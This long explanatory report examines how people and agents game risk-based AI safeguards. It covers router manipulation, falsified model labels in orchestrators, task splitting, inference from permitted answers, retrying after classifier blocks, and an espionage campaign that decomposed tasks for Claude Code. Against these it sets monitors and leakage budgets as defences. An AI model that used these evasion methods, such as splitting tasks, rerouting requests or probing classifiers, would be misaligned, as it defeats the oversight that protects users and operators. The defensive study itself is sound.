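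Some signals are costly to fake but still affordable. Suppose the firm stops phoning about a supplier after ten undisputed invoices, and avoiding the calls is worth $450 to the supplier. If a token job that adds one invoice to the record costs $100, a supplier will buy up to four, so one with only six real invoices can reach ten. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs have a simple form like this one, the best rule scores people on the costly signal and raises the threshold by the amount they are willing to fake. The firm should therefore require 14 invoices. A supplier with nine real invoices would then need five token jobs, which would cost $500, more than the $450 gain.

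Under the higher threshold, an honest supplier with exactly ten real invoices deserves to pass but must spend $400 on token jobs to do so. Researchers define the social burden as the least that a deserving person must spend to be accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts what deserving people actually spend, which would miss a supplier who gives up on passing and accepts the calls.

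Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam, but they only simulated the gaming. They treated a review's length as easy for spammers to change and its links as hard to change, because spam without its link loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and with partly wrong estimates of how hard each feature was to change.

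Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). An app paid participants if their phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. Participants could manipulate outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and the average length of their calls more easily than its variability. When they learned the rule, a standard model's performance fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to fake.

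A firm can't rely on keeping its rules secret to prevent gaming, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Claude Code doesn't depend on secrecy, since Anthropic provides a command that prints Claude Code's default blocking rules.

### Steering a request to another model

Routers that save money by sending easy questions to cheap models have the same weakness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested attacks that put extra text in front of a question to change which model receives it. They distinguish three aims: running up the operator's bill, degrading someone else's answers, and getting a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it. For the first two, the attacker typically intercepts another person's questions, while for the third the attacker is the user. (A user can also split a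 task so that each piece gets a low rating.)

The tests used four routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral, both now old. Without an attack, each router sent half the questions to each model. The table gives results for attackers who could see the router's scores. The redirection rates cover only questions that would otherwise have gone to the other model.

| Router's method | Maths questions redirected to the stronger model | Harmful requests redirected to the weaker model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before and after |
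|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a learned score for each model and question | 99% | 92% | 43% → 73% |
| Comparison with similar past questions | 90% | 45% | 45% → 59% |
| Small text classifier | 99% | 23% | 45% → 52% |
| Language model | 86% | 9% | 40% → 40% |

Attackers generally found it easier to redirect questions to the stronger model than to the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because extra text makes a question look more complex. Some of the text meant to send questions to the weaker model had the opposite effect. Attackers with no access to the router did worse but still redirected 41% to 90% of the maths questions to the stronger model.

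The harmful requests succeeded more often after redirection because Mixtral complied with 76% of them, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. Passing a suspicious request to a weaker model is therefore safe only if that model is good at refusing harmful requests or too weak to help with them.

Zhang and colleagues built a defence, RerouteGuard, that checks each question before it reaches the router. A small model compares the question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. RerouteGuard detected nearly all the known attacks and took about nine milliseconds per question. Having the four routers vote on each question stopped almost none of the attacks, because text that fooled one router usually fooled the others.

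The defence denies some honest users an answer. Zhang and colleagues give its average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. It was right about 96% of genuinely complex questions, so it would block about 400 of every 10,000. It also did worse against attackers who adapted to it with full access to its workings. They succeeded about 30% of the time, while those who could see only its scores never succeeded. The blocking tests covered attempts to reach the stronger model, so they provide less evidence about harmful requests sent to the weaker one.

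### A trusted name on the wrong agent

An attacker who can't change the request may be able to change how an agent appears to the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator could act only through four subagents, one of which had instructions to ignore risks, carry out an attack or seek more authority. The orchestrator saw a description of each subagent that could include its model's name, its tier, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks hid or falsified these details.

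The orchestrators gave work to the risky subagent in 64.2% of tasks when model names were true and in 79.1% when two subagents' names were swapped. Reversing the family labels raised this share from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share of tasks in which the risky subagent's advice determined what was done rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. Part of these increases could come from the models rather than the labels, because the models behind the labels also change in the paper's side-by-side examples.

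When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky advice in 72% of cases on average. When all four subagents had answered, the danger still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed its conclusion before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards. At the invoice firm, a second agent's warning about an account number would need to arrive before the payment.

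Mao and colleagues tried hiding the names and, separately, verifying that they were genuine. They used one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. The scores below measure the harm remaining at the end, from 0 to 100:

| Harness | No defence | Names hidden | Names verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
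| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Hiding the names improved 20 of the 24 scores in the experiment, including those for noticing risks and responding to new evidence. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, and the average task in OpenCode took 270 seconds instead of 153. Verifying the names increased final harm in all three. A verified name proves which model is running, but the model may still have a malicious instruction in its context.

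The invoice firm can avoid much of this problem by having its software set each agent's permissions and not letting the orchestrator grant any. Renaming the extraction agent after a famous model then wouldn't allow it to make payments.

### An agent's case for its own action

An agent can also influence its rating by explaining itself. It might tell the reviewer that the user implicitly approved an action, or that a file certainly belongs to the agent. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's own messages from auto mode's classifier. It also removes tool results, because planted text usually enters through them.

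In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore chose to let it read only the user's messages and the tool calls.

This arrangement hides from the classifier where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. At the invoice firm, it couldn't distinguish an account number in the payee records from one in a stranger's email. Labels like those in CaMeL could identify the source without showing the classifier any of the email's text.

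Removing the agent's messages also removes evidence against it, since its reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless. Anthropic considers a separate monitor that reads the reasoning a useful complement, because each can catch cases the other would miss.

An agent that can't argue with the classifier can still retry after a block, and the reason it receives with each block may teach it something about the classifier's limits. The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so a classifier that blocks one will probably block most of the rest. But retrying takes an agent almost no effort, which is a good reason to call in a person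 after repeated blocks.

### Users who empty the tiers

The people a rating system protects can defeat it without meaning any harm. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (Anthropic earlier put the figure at 93%), but this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. Even a user who never makes a mistake would spend nearly three hours reading for each danger caught. Approving without reading saves time every day, while the damage comes rarely and may fall on someone else.

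Users can avoid prompts by writing an allow rule, which approves a class of commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything. An interpreter can do nearly everything a shell can, so both kinds of rule move almost every command into the tier that needs no approval.

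Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule made it too broad. Otherwise, about a quarter of users have an overly broad rule. Either way, the use of overly broad rules is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

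Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, so the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter to run, still apply. The broad rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

This takes some extra computation, which Anthropic has stopped charging for on most subscription plans. It also leaves gaps, because the company has to recognise which rules are dangerously broad, and it says any list of them will "inevitably be incomplete". Users who dislike the change can still turn off all the checks. The measure will therefore work best if auto mode interrupts people so rarely that they have little reason to leave it.

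### Making attempts cost more

Strategic classification suggests another remedy, which is to charge for attempts. Anthropic bills developers for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output:

| Reason for refusal | Billed |
|---|---|
| Biological harm | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Yes |
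| Cyber harm | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it applies only to categories in which the company has measured few false positives. This spares most honest users, but it also lets attackers probe the cybersecurity classifier without paying for early refusals, although those requests still count towards their usage limits.

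The charge for refused requests is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price for a leading model of $5 per million input tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, a refused request of 500 tokens costs a quarter of a cent, and 10,000 of them cost $25. Even a price several times higher would not change the conclusion. But a biologist who submits a 200,000-token collection of papers would pay $1 for a false alarm, and would pay again for the fallback model's answer. The charge may do more to discourage idle probing, or attacks that need very long requests.

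### Rules that no user can waive

Auto mode also has hard denials, which apply even when the user asks for the action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. A user who needs to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A hard denial prevents the classifier from mistaking a vague remark for consent, and an attacker gains nothing by writing in the user's name. But it also blocks legitimate work, such as sending the ledger to an outside auditor. If the accountant leaves auto mode to send it and forgets to switch back, the agent's later actions lose the classifier's protection too. It is safer for the accountant to run that one command personally. The denial also fails when the classifier doesn't detect the action, which sometimes happens.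 A company that needs a stronger guarantee should remove the agent's connection to the outside.

A rule that only adds points to a risk score gives much weaker protection. Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate this with a router that sets a quality standard of 0.950 and penalizes models that fall short. A cheap model with a quality of 0.949 costs $0.0006 per request, while a model that meets the standard costs $0.015. At a penalty of $2 per unit of missing quality, the shortfall adds only $0.002, so the router still picks the cheap model. They argue that the router should exclude the cheap model if the standard is mandatory.

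The invoice firm should treat the phone call for a new account number in the same way. If an unverified account number only adds points to the risk rating, a thief can offset them with calm wording, a hijacked mailbox and a long record of real invoices. Those signals won't help the thief if the payment software refuses any new account number until the accountant has recorded a call to the phone number on file. However, honest suppliers who can't be reached by phone will have to wait for their money.

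## Why harmless pieces can add up to a harmful whole

A payment limit can be as firm as the rule about phone calls and still fail if someone splits the payment. Suppose the invoice firm's payment agent needs a person's approval for anything above $5,000. A crooked clerk who wants to send $40,000 to an accomplice can ask for eight payments of $5,000. The router correctly rates each payment as low risk, so even the highest rating in the set is low, and the firm loses $40,000 without a person reviewing any of the payments.

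Adding up the eight amounts would catch this, but risks don't always add. Reading the same invoice eight times is hardly riskier than reading it once. Other steps can do harm only in combination. Entering a false account number for Harcourt costs the firm nothing until it pays Harcourt, and paying the account on record is routine. If a thief gets both done, the firm loses the full amount of the invoice. The risk of a set of subtasks can therefore equal the highest single risk, the sum of the risks, or far more than the sum, and rating each subtask separately doesn't show which.

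### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the case of the false account number to its simplest form. One agent has capability u₁, such as changing a payee record. Another has u₂, such as making a payment. Under a single rule, u₁ and u₂ together make possible a forbidden outcome f, such as stealing a payment, that neither agent can reach alone. An ordinary diagram with arrows from one capability to the next can't represent this directly, because each arrow means that one capability is enough to reach the next. Spera's arrows start from a set of capabilities and apply only when the whole set is present.

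With such a diagram, a program can quickly check whether a team of agents is safe. It starts with the agents' combined capabilities, adds whatever the rules make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the result includes a forbidden capability, the team is unsafe. The invoice firm may have followed least privilege by giving record changes and payments to different agents, but the check would reveal that an orchestrator commanding both agents recombines the two powers.

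Security engineers have known for decades, as Spera acknowledges, that combined permissions can be dangerous. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from public tests of tool-using agents and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on several others at once. Most of those combinations were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous. But it does suggest that checking capabilities one at a time would miss much of what agents do.

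The check finds only combinations that somebody has written a rule for, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of capabilities for an agent, and counts every ordered sequence of different capabilities that a skill allows. A skill with three capabilities allows 15 sequences, so vetting two such skills separately covers 30. If the skills have no capability in common, an agent with both can carry out 1,956. If all of these are safe, each skill is safe too, because its sequences are among them, but both skills can be safe on their own while some of the other 1,926 sequences are harmful.

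*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about groups of agents. It also proves that checking even one agent is PSPACE-complete when the agent's memory and running time are limited, so no known method is fast for every such agent. A firm can still check a small team of agents for the few combinations it fears most.

### Many small facts

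Designers of multilevel databases faced the same problem with classified information. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the National Computer Security Center, describes aggregation, in which a collection of facts deserves a higher classification than any single fact in it.

Sometimes the sensitive information is the link between two facts. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless, while the record of who earns what is sensitive. Designers can keep the link in a separate table with a higher label, but agents can recreate it without that table. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes an experiment in which each agent had only part of the data, such as a table matching ID numbers to names or one matching the same numbers to products. No agent's data showed who had which product, but anyone who questioned several agents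 could work it out. The invoice firm would have this problem if its agents all used the same supplier numbers. It could give each agent its own set of numbers and keep the key that matches them in the ledger.

In other cases, information becomes sensitive only when enough of it is collected. An intelligence agency may treat each entry in its telephone book as unclassified but the whole book as classified. The US Army treated its list of units in the same way. For a communications network, news of one broken circuit is harmless, but a list of every broken circuit could show an attacker where one more failure would bring the network down. Ashby and colleagues found no general mechanism for enforcing such rules, partly because the agencies hadn't said what they were protecting. The telephone book might reveal the total number of staff, the size of one department or the names of people with special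 skills, and each of these would need a different limit.

*Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that deserves classification and that the items don't reveal individually. The previous order used the same wording. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation because it was storing and sending so much data.

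A label on the government's copy protects little when the items are easy to find, since an adversary can compile them too. It can protect more when collecting the items takes months or when no outsider has them all. Ashby and colleagues present these rules as a compromise, because an agency that treated every telephone number as secret would find it hard to do business.

The order's test is useful to a firm that rates risks because someone has to name what the collection reveals to apply it. One unpaid invoice reveals little about the invoice firm, but a list of all its unpaid invoices might show that it is running out of money. The firm can give such a list a higher risk tier in advance only if someone has noticed what it reveals.

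### Answers that give away another answer

The survey's other problem is inference, in which someone works out a forbidden fact from permitted answers. Suppose the invoice firm has a payroll agent that gives out totals but never an individual salary. If the total for all ten employees is $640,000 and the total for everyone except the accountant is $562,000, the accountant earns $78,000.

A rule against totals for small groups wouldn't help, because nine and ten are both large groups in this firm. Researchers call a sequence of innocent-looking queries like this a tracker. Ashby and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Dorothy Denning and others that trackers can always recover the answers to restricted queries.

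The person asking also knows things that aren't in the database. If pay depends only on job grade and the pay scale is public, anyone who learns the accountant's grade can work out the salary. To hide the salary, the firm must also hide the grade, and perhaps other facts that reveal it. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su, 1991) proved that blocking inferences of this kind with the least loss of information is NP-complete.

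Database researchers tried many remedies, each with a serious drawback:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise labels | Hide enough data to break the inference | Honest users lose access, and some facts are already public |
| Keep a history | Compare each query with what the user has already seen | It is cumbersome and misses many inferences, and users can pool their answers |
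| Set a quota | Limit how many related records each user may see | The published method handled only simple queries on one table |
| Blur the data | Round figures, drop extreme cases or add false records | A working database becomes less accurate |
| Review the logs | Look for users who have collected unusually much | It comes after the event, and a patient collector can avoid notice |

Ashby and colleagues give the example of a quota on 1,000 records split into ten blocks of 100. If a collection of more than 300 records is sensitive, each user may see only three blocks. A user whose job requires a record from a fourth block can't do that job, and two users with no blocks in common can still combine theirs to get 600 records.

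Blurring figures works better for published statistics than for payroll. The US Census Bureau, for example, releases a separate sample with names removed and some figures altered. If the payroll agent rounded its totals to the nearest $50,000, it would report $650,000 and $550,000. The accountant's salary could then be anything from $50,000 to $150,000, but the totals would be too imprecise to run a payroll.

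None of these remedies worked in every case, because the danger depends on what the data mean, which the database only partly records, and on what the user already knows, which it hardly records at all. Ashby and colleagues concluded that database software alone couldn't completely solve either aggregation or inference.

### A budget for leaks

A language model can answer questions on far more subjects than a payroll database, so it gives attackers many more ways to infer forbidden information. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who force a model to produce a forbidden answer from those who collect permitted answers and infer the rest. A filter that judges one answer at a time is designed for the first kind of attacker.

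In their experiment, a small model questioned a larger one that had filters on its input and output, then answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. By the researchers' measure, the small model learned 1.5 to 2.4 times as much by collecting permitted answers as it did with a standard method of forcing forbidden ones, and it set off the filters less often. One of the four differences in learning could be due to chance, and the models are now old, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current ones.

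The measure compares the attacker's confidence in the forbidden answer before the questioning, p, with its confidence afterwards, p′:

leakage = p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

Expected impermissible leakage is the average of this quantity over the replies the system might give, summed over every forbidden conclusion. It does not increase when an attacker becomes certain of something harmless. Glukhov and colleagues define a (k, ε) censorship mechanism as one that keeps the expected leakage at or below ε for any k questions from any attacker in a chosen set.

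Checking every possible set of k questions is impractical, so they also consider a limit of ε₁ on each single answer. Over k answers, this guarantees only that

total leakage ≤ kε₁ + D

D measures how far the answers depend on one another for reasons other than the secret. If the secret alone determines every answer, D is zero and the combined leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. In the payroll example, D accounts for nearly all of the leak. The total for nine people reveals nothing about the accountant's pay, and the total for ten reveals little while the other salaries are unknown. Each answer could pass a strict limit, but subtracting one total from the other gives the accountant's exact pay.

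A leakage budget is easiest to work out when D is zero. Take again the confidential 20-bit price, which a supplier could extract with yes-or-no questions at one bit each. The firm decides to tolerate a leak of two bits over 100 questions, which would still leave about a quarter of the possible prices. Its limit per answer is

ε₁ = 2 / 100 = 0.02 bits

Glukhov and colleagues propose to meet such a limit by giving the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The probability of a real answer is the limit divided by the most that one answer could leak:

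t = 0.02 / 1 = 2%

The supplier then gets an average of two real answers per 100 questions. An honest supplier with a legitimate query gets real answers at the same rate, so the service loses 98% of its usefulness to them. If the firm planned for only ten questions, t, the chance of a real answer, would rise to 20%, but a supplier who asked 100 could then learn the whole price.

A firm that recognised the supplier every time could answer two questions and refuse the rest. Random blanks are meant for a service that can't link one conversation to the next. But they still assume a maximum number of questions, and an attacker who returns under another name can ask that many again.

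Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any such mechanism can be. Roughly, the closer an honest person's question is to a forbidden one, the less that person can learn beyond ε, so a toxicologist would lose much more than someone asking about tax. The main practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to calculate the most that a language model's answer could reveal to any attacker. The experiments tested the attack but not the defence, which is supported only by proofs.

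Later work has focused on how many queries an attacker needs. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) calculates the minimum by dividing the size of the secret by the amount leaked per answer. At 0.05 bits per answer, extracting the 20-bit price would take at least 400 queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found a similar relationship in tests on seven models. It also reported that revealing a model's reasoning or word probabilities cut the typical number of queries for one kind of attack from thousands to tens.

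*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its ordinary answers still carry some information about the secret. Each of the mail agent's answers may therefore leak something about the invoice firm's prices, so the firm has more reason to keep them out of the agent's context than to limit the number of answers.

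### How the law treats split deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives anyone with something to hide a reason to split a deposit. To help counter this, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Deposits at all the bank's domestic branches count together. Someone who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, but could avoid it by making the second deposit the next day.

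Congress closed that gap in 1986 by making the splitting itself a crime. *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (Govinfo) sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The definition bank examiners use, in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, covers any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, so a depositor can't escape it by staying under a daily total or using a second bank.

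The crime depends on purpose, however. According to the examiners' manual, a bank should consider a customer's history and other relevant facts before concluding that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are meant to evade the rule, since a shop might take in that much cash. A computer can check daily totals, but customers can easily evade that check by splitting deposits across days. The ban on splitting is harder to evade, but enforcing it requires judging what someone intended.

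Even to calculate the daily total, a bank must decide who counts as one person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who puts $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into an employer's account. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows the same person made both deposits. Two companies with one owner normally count separately, but a bank may combine them if they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. FinCEN says no rule covers every case.

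The US Treasury is considering raising reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long relationship would then work somewhat like a trust level based on past conduct, which a patient criminal could try to build up.

### What an AI service would have to add up

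The invoice firm can adapt the daily total to its own payments, which are all in dollars and have a named recipient, but it still has to decide which payments to add together. A total for each invoice would catch eight payments against one invoice, but not eight forged invoices. A monthly total for each supplier would catch both, but an honest supplier who receives $1,500 a week would pass $5,000 in the fourth week. The firm could set a higher limit for suppliers with a regular pattern. It would also need a total for each clerk, in case the clerk has eight accomplices with one account each.

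A company that offers a general-purpose model often can't tell which requests come from the same person. A user may open several accounts, divide the work among different companies' models, or run an open-weight model privately. The verification programmes for cybersecurity work help a company identify some of its users, but they don't show what those users ask other companies' models. Banks have a similar problem, since the ban on splitting covers deposits at several banks, but someone still has to recognise that the deposits are connected.

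Requests also have no common unit. Deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 add up to $11,000 in any order, but two answers may be worth nothing together or may complete a dangerous plan, depending on how they combine and what the user already knows. The nearest thing to a common unit is the bit, which measures information, but a company can't read the number of bits off a conversation as a bank reads the amount off a deposit slip. Bits also differ in risk, since one about a supplier's price is much less dangerous than one about a weapon.

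The right time window is harder to choose for information than for cash, because information stays useful. Someone could ask for the firm's payroll total in May, wait for the accountant to leave, and ask again in June. If nothing else had changed, the difference would be the accountant's monthly pay. A window of several months would catch this, but the service would have to keep records of conversations for that long. An honest user's running total would also keep growing, so a fixed limit would eventually stop many people who had done nothing wrong.

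Splitting a task is also weaker evidence of bad intent in an AI system than splitting a transaction is at a bank. Orchestrators routinely split legitimate jobs, and least privilege is a good reason to send each executor only the part it needs. A ban on splitting would rule out most useful work by teams of agents. The service has to judge what the pieces would accomplish together, because an executor that has received only one piece usually can't.

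## How to watch the whole task

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. The operators hid their aim of stealing data by giving Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and by saying they worked for security firms testing defences.

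Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but the attackers' software tracked the operation and combined the results from different sessions, so the attackers could follow the whole task while Claude handled it a piece at a time. The "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The volume of requests may have contributed, since Anthropic says the campaign made thousands at its peak, often several per second. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying victims and authorities. By then some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

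Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and human investigation.

### What a stateful monitor does

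A classifier that judges one action at a time has little chance against a campaign like this. A stateful monitor remembers earlier steps and judges them together. Its designers have to decide:

- What it reads: the whole transcript, only the user's messages, or only the agent's actions.
- How often it judges: before every tool call, after every message, or once a day.
- What it remembers: everything, the latest messages, the most suspicious ones, or a short summary.
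- When it acts: the suspicion score at which it blocks the task or calls a person.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write the moment of the first alarm as

t* = min{ t ∈ C : σ_t ≥ θ }

Here C is the set of points at which the monitor judges, σ_t is its suspicion score at point t, and θ is the threshold.

For the crooked clerk's eight payments of $5,000, a monitor that checks before each payment and records the payees might reach its threshold at the third payment, after the firm has lost $10,000. If it checked only at night, the firm could lose all $40,000. A lower threshold might stop the second payment, but it would also delay payment to every honest supplier who sends two invoices.

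### Judging what the agent does

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, which they used to compare 17 monitor configurations. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns planted text meant to hijack the agent. The rest are harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses.

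They measured how well each monitor separated harmful runs from harmless ones using the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful runs caught against the share of harmless runs flagged as the threshold is lowered. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

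The table gives results for four monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model. The shares caught were measured at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught | Injections: AUC | Injections: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, for harmful action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Everything so far, for harmful content | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | – |
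| Everything so far, for harm in the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | over 99% |
| Quotations that another model picks from everything so far | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | over 99% |

The monitor that judged content did best on split tasks but was useless on injections, where no threshold brought its false alarms below 63%. This is probably because the harmless runs also contained planted text, which the agent ignored while finishing the user's job. A monitor that judges content finds an attack in both kinds of run, while one that judges actions can tell them apart. The invoice firm would still want to know that a criminal had sent instructions to its mail agent, but it wouldn't need to stop an agent that had ignored them.

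Surprisingly, the monitor with no memory (first row) still reached 0.90 on split tasks. Many of the pieces must look suspicious on their own once the agent acts on them. Memory should matter more against an attacker who chooses less suspicious pieces. The transcripts are also artificial, since one model wrote all the agents' messages and made up the tools' replies.

### Flagging at the right moment

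AUC ignores timing, so a monitor can score well even if it raises the alarm after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window for each harmful run:

W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the step that carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between them.

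In one 72-message transcript, a user gets an agent to steal employees' passwords. The agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be based only on a web search, and a flag at message 71 would come too late.

On injections, the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in 95% of harmful runs. On split tasks, the best monitor did so in 50% of harmful runs, and the monitor that judged content did so in 17%. These figures overstate performance because the researchers picked each threshold to suit the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the scores on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

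Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An injection turns a harmless run into a harmful one in a single step, so there is little to flag beforehand. A split task builds up through searches, drafts and other preparation, and the monitors raised flags before the agent had done anything wrong. Some of these errors were trivial, because the monitor that judged content often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful step, which counts as early. Allowing a four-message margin raised scores by 14 to 27 points.

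An early flag on a harmful run is a much smaller failure than a late one because it prevents the harm, but the reviewer sees only the preparation. If the invoice firm's monitor flags the clerk for asking what the approval limit is, the accountant will probably dismiss the alarm and may be slower to believe the next one. Where harm starts is also partly a matter of opinion. When two models marked it independently in 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them.

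### Misuse spread over many queries

Each Oxford transcript contains the whole task, but a patient attacker can spread questions over weeks of separate conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a set of biology and cybersecurity questions to study this. Each question had to meet three criteria:

1. Weak models without safeguards usually get it wrong.
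2. A strong model with safeguards refuses to answer it.
3. Strong models that are willing to answer agree on the answer.

Without the first criterion, the attacker wouldn't need the strong model, and without the second, the attacker could ask it for the answer directly. The third makes it likely that a correct answer exists. Only about 1% of the candidate questions passed, which left 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

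In the main test, a weak model split each biology question into smaller ones, put those to a strong model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the strong model, this method answered 51% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered about 1% when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The weak model got about 30% when it did all the work itself, so using GPT-5 gained the attacker about 20 percentage points.

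A classifier that judged one prompt at a time barely detected the split questions, with an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on similar ones. The researchers then tried two kinds of memory. A rolling window keeps each user's most recent prompts. It worked when half of a user's prompts were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of the window by asking many ordinary questions. A buffer keeps up to 30 of the prompts the classifier rated most suspicious, however old they are.

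With the buffer, the AUC of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the small trained classifier rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The buffer evidently doesn't help much unless the model is good enough to work out how the stored pieces fit together.

Most of the buffer's alarms were still false. At settings that caught 90% to 99% of harmful users, only 12% to 19% of the flags were correct. That held even when one prompt in 4,000 was harmful, a rate at which flags from single-prompt checks were almost never correct. A company couldn't reasonably ban everyone the buffer flagged, but its investigators could start from those flags. Where attackers are rarer than in the test, even fewer flags would be correct.

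### A checklist of what a user has collected

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) first measured how much attackers gain from spreading a task out. Across nine models, harmful tasks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% over one conversation and 37.4% over separate sessions, though two of the models showed no real increase. A task counted as a success if the attacker obtained at least half of its components.

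Their monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts break each kind of attack into components in advance. For every session, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component 1 if they supplied it and 0 if they didn't. Magnet then combines the sessions:

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ v_n

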